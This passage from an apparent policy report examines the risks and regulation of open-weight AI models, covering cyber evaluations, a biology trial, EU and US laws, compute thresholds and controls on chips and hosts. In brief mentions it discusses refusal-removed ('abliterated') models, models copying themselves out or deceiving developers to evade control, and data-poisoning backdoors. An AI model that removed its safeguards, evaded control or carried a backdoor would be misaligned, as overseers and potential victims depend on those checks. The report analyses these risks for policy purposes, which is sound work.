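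AISI warns against applying its figures beyond cyber capabilities. It also doesn't claim that the gap will last. In April 2026 the hosted models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI's results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

Kimi K3 came out in the same month as AISI's analysis and had not caught up with those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model scored 32% on a test of writing attack code for known flaws in Chrome, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not achieve the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 tasks on average.

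In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models completed it six and seven times. The testers had switched off the hosted models' external safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

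For defenders, that one success matters more than the average. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help, once somebody has given it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and always contained a route to the goal, so a well-run company would be a harder target. But the brewery probably has nobody watching its network at night, and an attacker who can try ten small businesses needs only one success. For such a business, the marginal risk of open-weight models is no longer as low as Kapoor and colleagues judged it in 2024.

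### Can a model help a novice in a laboratory?

In biology, a gap in test scores is less informative, because an attacker has to do physical work with living material. The best direct evidence comes from a randomised laboratory trial, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes as the largest public one of its kind. The trial compared how well novices with and without access to language models could carry out techniques that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

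Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without. With so few successes in either group, a difference this small could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the models made people worse at the work. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

The result still matters because models from before the trial had already beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Using models that score well on those tests evidently didn't make beginners competent in the laboratory. The scores OpenAI collected for gpt-oss, or Meta published for Muse Glimmer, are therefore weak evidence that a model would help an attacker in practice.

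The trial is a reason to doubt confident claims that models had already made biological weapons easy to produce by 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk from models of late 2026. Its participants used hosted models from mid-2025, and even open-weight models have since outperformed some of those. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 147.3 for o3. Newer models may be better at noticing what a novice has done wrong and explaining how to fix it, or most people may still fail at the hands-on work. Someone would have to repeat the trial with newer models to find out.

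### Known misuse, and misuse that nobody would see

The clearest documented harm from open-weight models comes from image generators. Kapoor and colleagues cite several cases in which people used them to make fake sexual images of others without consent. The victims could see the images, so the harm became known even though no provider was monitoring the software.

Crimes that involve a text model are harder to trace to the model. If someone uses a local model to plan a burglary or improve a fraudulent email, the victim sees only the burglary or the email. The police might find the model if they seize the computer, but they would have to catch the person first and think to look for it.

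Much of the public evidence of misuse concerns hosted models, which is to be expected because only their providers keep records. CBS News notes that Anthropic's oversight of Claude made it possible to discover the misuse related to biological weapons. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. Such cases show that some criminals and militants use hosted services, but not how many others have chosen a local model to avoid being monitored.

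A lack of reports about local models is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare, because there would be few reports even if misuse were common. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 results for "abliterated", a term for models modified to remove their refusals, so there is plenty of interest in unrestricted models. But people also want these models for fiction, research and private curiosity, so the number of results doesn't show how many people use them for crime.

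Harm is often easier to observe than the tool used to cause it. If open-weight models made burglars or hackers far more effective, burglaries or hacks would eventually become more common, whether or not anyone identified the model. Similarly, the absence of mass-casualty biological attacks is evidence that no widely available model has yet made them easy. It is less useful for predicting the effect of the next model. A moderate increase in fraud or hacking could have many causes other than open-weight models.

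### What defenders gain

Security teams also benefit from models they can run themselves. As Hugging Face found after the July attack, investigating an attack can trigger a hosted model's safeguards meant to stop attacks, and the investigators can't switch them off.

The chipmaker NVIDIA generalises from situations like this, arguing in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that defenders who can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most". A company under attack may also be unwilling to send its stolen passwords and customer records to another company for analysis.

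The Hugging Face case shows that defenders sometimes need a model without a provider's filters, but it doesn't show that everyone must be able to download one. A provider could approve security teams in advance for a hosted model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with its selected partners. However, a model on a company's own disk is more dependable, because a small company is unlikely to have been approved before its first emergency, and the provider might be unavailable or, as in this case, its model might block the work.

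Defenders can also use open-weight models to simulate attacks on their own networks as often as they like. AISI, which warns about the risks of publishing weights, relies on access to weights for some of its safety research.

Attackers get the same models, so the benefit to defenders depends on who makes better use of them. A large bank can afford to have Kimi K3 search its systems for flaws every night, but the brewery can't, and it may not even install fixes that others have found. Publishing a model could make the bank safer and the brewery less safe.

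### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute became very public in the summer of 2026, when reports suggested that US officials were considering barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic.

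Much of the letter is about the economy. The signatories argue that open-weight models let start-ups, hospitals and universities use advanced AI without paying the highest prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of published models and can't easily trace altered versions. But they oppose a ban because they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and closed models can also be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They add that many independent researchers could find and repair weaknesses in an open model, as programmers do with open-source software.

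Dario Amodei replied a few days later in a post that Anthropic published. He denied that the company had ever asked for a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the letter on access, customers' control and, at least for some uses, competition.

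He disagreed with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Both sides have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, while Anthropic sells access to hosted models that compete with them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the risks to protect its business. The article also mentions claims that OpenAI still lobbies against open weights despite signing the letter. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show whether either argument is correct.

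The positions are closer than the argument suggested. The letter's signatories and Amodei both oppose a ban, and the signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms, which leaves room for testing. The difficult case is a model that fails the tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post that takes a neutral position on the letter, points out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that happens, Amodei's support for harmless open models would no longer cover the best ones, and he doesn't say in his post whether a developer should be allowed to publish them.

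### Why cyber and biological threats may differ

The letter's defensive argument is strongest for software. If an attacker can use a model to find a flaw in a widely used program, a defender can use the same model to find it, and the program's maker can send a fix to millions of machines within days. Hosted models usually reach a given ability first, and AISI describes the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

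That is enough time to repair much important software, provided that people install the repairs. Many don't, and some old machines can't be updated at all. Defenders therefore have an advantage in cybersecurity, but it is uneven.

Amodei worries that biology is different because there is no equivalent of a software update for the human body. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. If he is right, access to the same model wouldn't help defenders enough, and a lead of a few months over open-weight models would be too short to matter much.

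His scenario depends on a model being able to remove the practical obstacles, and the trial with novices gives some reason to doubt this, at least for the models of 2025. Kapoor and colleagues also note that information may not be the main barrier to a biological attack, in which case governments might do better to intervene at later stages.

Astral Codex Ten gives a different reason to wait. Before AI makes an attack a thousand times more effective, it will make one twice as effective, so the first disasters should be small enough to serve as warnings. Most known attempts at bioterrorism have killed nobody, and governments tend to react strongly once people die. On this view, campaigning for restrictions now would use up political goodwill on measures that governments will adopt anyway after the first serious incident.

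This is plausible for hacking, which happens every day, so an increase would soon be noticeable. It is less convincing for biology, because attacks are so rare. The blog post itself gives the best counterargument, which is that models might go from slightly useful to extremely useful before anyone attempts a biological attack. If somebody attempts one every two years on average, and models make that jump in one year, there is about a 60% chance that the year would pass without an attempt, and so without a warning. Astral Codex Ten replies that better tools would probably also encourage more attempts, and that the damage from hacking alone would be enough to make governments act.

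Even a timely warning would help less with an open-weight model than with a hosted one. A government could forbid the publication of further models, but copies of the one that helped the attacker would still be on thousands of disks. This is tolerable if the attack exploits a software flaw, because repairing the flaw makes the attack useless. But if the attack uses a new biological virus, the model would stay useful to attackers until a vaccine or some other defence was ready, which could take years.

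## Do laws apply when a model is trained, used internally or released?

The European Union and three US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. Some of the duties begin before anyone outside the company can use the model, but most depend on release. The laws treat hosting a model and publishing its weights almost identically, although a developer can withdraw only a hosted model. They impose almost no duties on a private person who downloads the weights and changes them.

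Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model called Heron using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the laws usually call it a FLOP (floating-point operation). The company first stores Heron, then lets its staff use it, then sells access through an API, and finally publishes the weights.

Each of these laws has a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. The EU's strictest rules start at 10²⁵ operations and the states' rules at 10²⁶, so Heron is large enough for all of them. The duties build up from one row of the table to the next:

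| State of Heron | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored after training | Notify the Commission, assess risks and protect the weights, if the company plans to offer Heron in the EU | Publish and follow a plan for protecting the weights; report critical incidents | None |
| Used internally | Full duties if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU | Cover internal use in the plan; send the state regular summaries of risk assessments | None |
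| Hosted for customers | Full duties | Publish a transparency report | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release |
| Weights published | Full duties, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover Heron | The same as for hosting | Reportedly exempt |

New York and Illinois have laws much like California's, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

### When is a model on the EU market?

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list an API, a chatbot, a public download and a copy installed on a customer's own machines among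 their examples. Heron is therefore on the market from the day its first European customer can use the API. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act uses a separate term, "putting into service", for AI systems, such as a chatbot or an agent built around a model. It covers supplying a system to someone for its first use and starting to use one's own system in the EU. If a provider builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

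The Commission's examples are narrower than that rule, which read alone could cover every internal tool. Internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Using Heron to screen job applicants in Paris or process European customers' insurance claims would count. Using it only to help researchers design the next model probably wouldn't. The answer is less clear if Heron writes most of the code for a product that the company sells in Europe. The company could reasonably argue that its programmers would manage without the model, and the Commission says only that such cases need individual assessment.

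### Duties before the model reaches the market

A stored model isn't on the market, but providers of the most advanced models already have to assess its risks and protect its weights. These duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which the Commission counts from the start of the large pretraining run.

They also have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission tells them to estimate the total before the training run starts, which means the notification can be due before the model exists.

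However, these rules apply only to providers, which the Act defines as those who place a model on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the company plans to sell Heron in Europe, it should notify the Commission. If it keeps the model for its own research, it has a good argument that it has no obligations to the Commission, however capable Heron is, though only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question.

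### Systemic risk and the open-source exemption

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable in the world and therefore carries "systemic risk". The company can contest this, for instance by showing that Heron is less capable than the leading models, but the Commission doesn't accept good safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the category. The Commission can also add a smaller model if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

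The provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any risks the tests reveal. The provider must also protect the weights and the machines that hold them, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, counts serious security breaches as incidents, including theft of the weights and a model copying itself out.

A provider that publishes its model's weights may not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

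The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it limits use to research or requires large companies to get separate permission, but it may include proportionate safety restrictions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the exemption never applies to a model with systemic risk, so the company can't avoid any of its duties by giving Heron away.

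That limit is sensible because a dangerous model doesn't become safer when anyone can download it. But the Act adds no extra duties for open weights, even though the developer can't correct mistakes after release. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice says that developers can hardly monitor a published model, and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

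The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, require safety measures, order recalls and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Heron's developer, that would be $60 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

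Once the weights are public, a recall could stop the company from offering Heron but couldn't remove other people's copies.

### California's duties on internal use

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Hosting Heron and publishing its weights both count as deploying it. Giving access to a few selected partners, like the companies that received Claude Mythos Preview, seems to count too. The definition excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so the company can send Heron to an outside testing firm without deploying it.

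The company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys Heron, listing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Because its revenue is above $500 million, the company must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and disclose how far outsiders were involved in them. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

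The risk can come from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the definition also covers a model stored on a disk. A company with this much revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it deals with models that get around oversight. The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

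California thus regulates internal use more directly than the EU does. Its law covers a model that never leaves the company, even if no customer depends on it. The law requires the company to describe its own approach and keep to it, but sets no minimum level of security or maximum level of risk, so the company's duties depend on how much it plans to do.

Under the law's incident rules, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, and the same applies to loss of control over a model. If a thief copied Heron and nobody had yet been harmed, the company would not have to report the theft under those rules, but the EU's AI Office would expect a report.

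An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably meet the definition only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test like ExploitGym is designed to provoke deception.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

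New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act has the same computation and revenue thresholds as California's law, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated in New York, so Heron's developer can't avoid it by being based in California. As in California, large developers have to send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state.

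They also have to register, and New York opened an online portal for this in November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small compared with the EU's fines for a company of Heron's size.

Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes the same approach but adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires one. The audits could matter most for internal use, where outsiders otherwise depend on the company's own account of whether it follows its plan. The audit requirement won't start until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

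### The White House review

The federal government has a voluntary review programme for advanced models, which President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) explains that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the Treasury had 60 days to decide which models the programme would cover. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and rules out using the programme to create mandatory licences or approvals.

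The administration finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and discussed it with companies at the White House the next day. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, then reported that it would not apply to open-weight models, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy. In The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, unnamed sources also said that officials had told companies about the exemption at the meeting. The exemption reportedly covers American as well as Chinese open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

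The White House still hadn't published the framework more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so nobody outside the process could check these reports against it. Congress hadn't replaced the framework with binding rules either. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a federal bill on frontier models that its sponsor was still rewriting in November.

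There are practical reasons for the exemption. The best open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by months, so officials with limited time would learn more about new dangers by testing the hosted ones. In addition, many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers might not volunteer them for American tests.

But a review before release is most useful when the developer can't reverse the release, as with open weights. If the reports are right, Heron's developer could offer the hosted version for review and later publish the weights without another review. The earlier review would still be useful because the weights are the same, but it would probably have tested Heron with safeguards that downloaders can remove. A company that published its best model immediately would skip the review.

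### What compute thresholds miss

Legislators like compute thresholds because a company can estimate how much compute it will use before it trains a model, and small companies can easily see that the rules don't apply to them. The European Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the best criterion for now.

The usual estimate for a language model is

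training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. The formula gives the amount of text on which a developer would have to train some of the models discussed earlier before they crossed each threshold:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ (EU) | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ (US states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 103 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
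| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 62 trillion | 620 trillion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 330 trillion | 3,300 trillion |

Developers that disclose how many tokens they trained on usually report tens of trillions at most. Kimi K3 has therefore probably crossed the EU's threshold but not the states' threshold, even allowing for later training. Yet government testers found that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help. The other two models probably fall below both thresholds, although gpt-oss-120b scored within about a point of OpenAI's best hosted model on a biology test relevant to weapons.

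Distillation makes the problem worse, because the EU's guidelines exclude the computation used to train the large model whose answers the small one learns from. They include the computation used to generate private training data, but this is tiny by comparison. Suppose a company collected 16 million answers, about the number that Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of taking from Claude. If each answer had 1,000 tokens and came from a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3, generating them all would take about 3.3 × 10²¹ operations (two per active parameter for each token), or about one three-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

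The first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version instead adopted California's definition, which is based only on the total amount of computation.

Further training can also add a lot of capability for little computation. When a developer continues to train its own model, the extra operations count towards the total, but a few weeks of well-chosen training on hacking tasks might make the model much more dangerous while barely raising that total. The thresholds don't count the computation people use to run a model, even though a model can solve more problems when it works for longer and makes repeated attempts.

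Lowering the thresholds would catch more of these models, along with many harmless ones. A better remedy is the European Commission's power to designate a model below the EU threshold, but someone has to notice the model first, and for an open-weight model that may happen after publication. SB 53 grants no such power. California's legislature admits in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then need to pass another law. The law also requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

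### Who is responsible for a modified copy?

Suppose a man in Lyon downloads Heron, removes its refusals with a free tool and uses it at home to break into a neighbour's computer. He is responsible for the break-in under ordinary criminal law, as he would be with any other software. The AI laws add very little. He isn't a provider under the AI Act because he doesn't supply the model to anyone, and the Act exempts purely personal use from the duties it puts on users. He wouldn't be a frontier developer in California either, since he hasn't used anything like 10²⁶ operations.

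He might also upload the altered model for others. The Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be its new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For Heron, that would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If he couldn't find or estimate Heron's training computation, the limit would be a third of the EU's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

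Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of either amount. Even the long attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used 300 million tokens of biology text, about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training. Reaching one third would take roughly 600 times as many.

The rule protects ordinary users such as the brewery, which could fine-tune Heron on its old emails without taking on the duties of an AI company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that New York's law similarly doesn't treat businesses that only use, host or build on others' models as frontier developers. But computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. An hour of training that removes every refusal may change it far more than a month spent teaching the model Norwegian. The one-third test is only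 indicative, so the Commission could in theory still treat the uploader as a provider. This looks unlikely, because its FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they pass the one-third mark.

Heron's developer, not the website that hosts the download, remains the provider of the version it published. The developer has to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and a serious assessment would assume that some people will remove its refusals. None of these laws makes the developer responsible for everything that strangers do with altered copies. If one of those copies caused a catastrophe, the developer might have to report it in California, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether a copy that someone else has retrained is still the developer's model. Other laws determine whether victims could claim damages from the developer, since the Commission's guidelines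 expressly leave aside questions of liability.

The developer can also forbid harmful uses in its licence. Özcan and colleagues doubt that this achieves much, and mention the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue someone it can identify and take to court, so it is of little use against an anonymous uploader or a foreign army.

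In practice, responsibility for a modified copy falls mainly on the person who uses it to do harm. The US order of June 2026 follows this approach by directing the Justice Department to prioritize cybercrime committed with AI tools. But prosecutors can act only after a crime, and they have to find the culprit without the records a hosted provider would have kept.

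## What can governments control after the weights are public?

Governments cannot recall a model once people have copied its weights, but they can still restrict the chips that run it, regulate the companies that rent out those chips or sell access to the model, and help potential victims defend themselves. How well the first two measures work depends heavily on the model's size. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 TB, so most people who want to use it need somebody else's machines, whereas Qwen3.6-27B fits on one gaming graphics card.

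| Point of control | Who can act | A criminal who wants Kimi K3 | A criminal who wants Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments that control chip exports | Struggles to buy enough GPUs in a restricted country | Uses a gaming card |
| Cloud providers | The provider or its government | May fail an identity check or lose the machine | Doesn't need to rent one |
| Hosts of open models | The host or its government | Has to get past filters and account bans | Runs the model at home |
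| Download sites | The site or its government | Has to find another copy of a very large file | Gets a copy elsewhere in minutes |
| Businesses that build on the model | Regulators and government buyers | Notices no difference | Notices no difference |
| Targets of attack | Software makers and the owners of machines | Fails if the flaw is gone | Fails if the flaw is gone |

### Chips

Export controls work best on physical goods that come from a few suppliers, such as advanced AI chips. The United States requires a licence to send such chips to any company headquartered in China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), this requirement dates from November 2023 and applies even if the company receives the chips in another country.

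The controls mainly affect future models. They make it harder for Moonshot to train a successor to Kimi K3, but they don't affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have, and a criminal in Europe can still buy the chips.

Quartz (2026) describes suspicions that some Chinese companies have also got round the controls by buying Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Developers can also make do with fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which built highly competitive open-weight models despite the controls. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) points out that the chip shortage may even encourage Chinese companies to publish their weights, because outside developers then help to improve the models.

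The US government has loosened some of these controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, replaced its presumption of refusing licences for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review, as set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a condition that applies when buyers rent the chips out. Unless BIS agrees, nobody may transfer weights trained on those chips to users whom the licence doesn't name. Read literally, this would stop a customer from publishing a model it had trained on the rented chips.

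### Cloud providers

For several years, Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they couldn't legally buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, while datacentres in the region sold computing time to China. A new US rule against this took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using datacentres in third countries to get round the chip controls.

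The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any datacentre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100s.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At full speed, 750 of them would take about five months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, which Kimi K3 has probably passed. Real training runs are much less efficient and might take a year. The limit would therefore slow down a company training a leading model on rented chips, but it would do little to stop a company from running one, since 750 H100s have enough memory for about 30 copies of Kimi K3.

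Datacentres have to check who owns their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip exporters should keep records of these checks and treat missing information as a warning sign. A Chinese company could try to rent through a front company, or rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected datacentres. Splitting the work this way is practical for running many copies of a model but not for training one, because chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

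The rule may also face legal challenges. BIS used to say that its regulations didn't cover the sale of computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to change that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority.

Even if the rule survives, it applies to customers based on their nationality, not what they do, so it doesn't cover a thief in Ohio who rents a machine to run Kimi K3. The cloud provider can check his identity and close his account if someone reports him, but it normally doesn't see the prompts he sends to a model on a machine he controls.

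### Companies that host open models

Most people who want to use Kimi K3 will find it easier to go through a company that hosts it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer Chinese open-weight models. A host receives its customers' prompts, so it can filter them, keep records and ban accounts, much as Anthropic does with Claude. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access are often best placed to deal with misuse.

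A government could require hosts of the most capable models to identify their customers and screen for attacks, without restricting publication. This would stop many criminals who want Kimi K3's abilities but can't afford the hardware. Tse and colleagues think misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running them takes so much computing power and expertise. Such groups could still buy their own machines, and poorer criminals could look for a host in a country without the requirement.

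Hosts are unlikely to do enough screening voluntarily. Many companies can offer the same model, and the Manhattan Institute notes that competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing. A host that spent money on screening and blocked some legitimate work would risk losing customers to one that didn't.

According to Lawfare, a harsher proposal in the American debate would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Hosts would probably respond by dropping Kimi K3. Honest customers would lose a cheap model, but anyone with enough hardware could keep running it, with no host to notice misuse.

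Regulating hosts also becomes less effective as small models improve and fewer tasks require a host.

### Download sites

Governments could also order sites such as Hugging Face to remove a model. This would stop people who don't know where else to look, but not people who already have a copy or can get one from a foreign site or over BitTorrent, as people did with LLaMA. Kimi K3's size would slow sharing but not prevent it.

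Removing a model is harder when people have published altered versions of it. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from the Qwen family alone. A site could focus on removing versions that don't refuse requests, which people with no technical skill depend on, but others can quickly make and upload new ones.

In the United States, such an order might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include protections in case they do.

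### Export controls on weights

Export controls are similarly hard to apply to published weights. A chip seller can check each buyer, but a website can't check every visitor and still offer an open download. Just Security argues that controls on open models would probably hold back American developers while doing little to reduce foreign risks or misuse at home. Khawam (2026) thinks the controls can still work at the right chokepoints, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

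Unpublished weights are easier to control because only a few companies hold them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this gap. A company might therefore have needed a licence to copy a model's weights to a foreign datacentre, but not to publish them.

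The Trump administration never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before some requirements were due to start, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to apply it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department formally withdrew the rule only in November 2026, as part of the new rule on rented chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this removed the control on model weights.

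By then the government had shown that it could control a hosted model without such a rule, when its letter to Anthropic led to the shutdown of Fable 5 in June. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. A letter could not have shut down Kimi K3 once its weights were public. This difference makes Chinese models more attractive to foreign customers, and President Macron warned at the G7 summit that the American power to "turn off the switch" would also hurt American AI companies.

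### Businesses that build on the models

Governments can more easily influence legitimate businesses, especially those that sell to them. In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a report with 12 recommendations on Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want to ban these models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An order already keeps DeepSeek off federal civilian systems.

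The chairmen worry about hidden flaws and dependence on China, and there is some evidence of flaws. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 study by the security company CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic such as Tibet. Other researchers found that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. But the institute knows of no public evidence that a state has planted one in a Chinese model.

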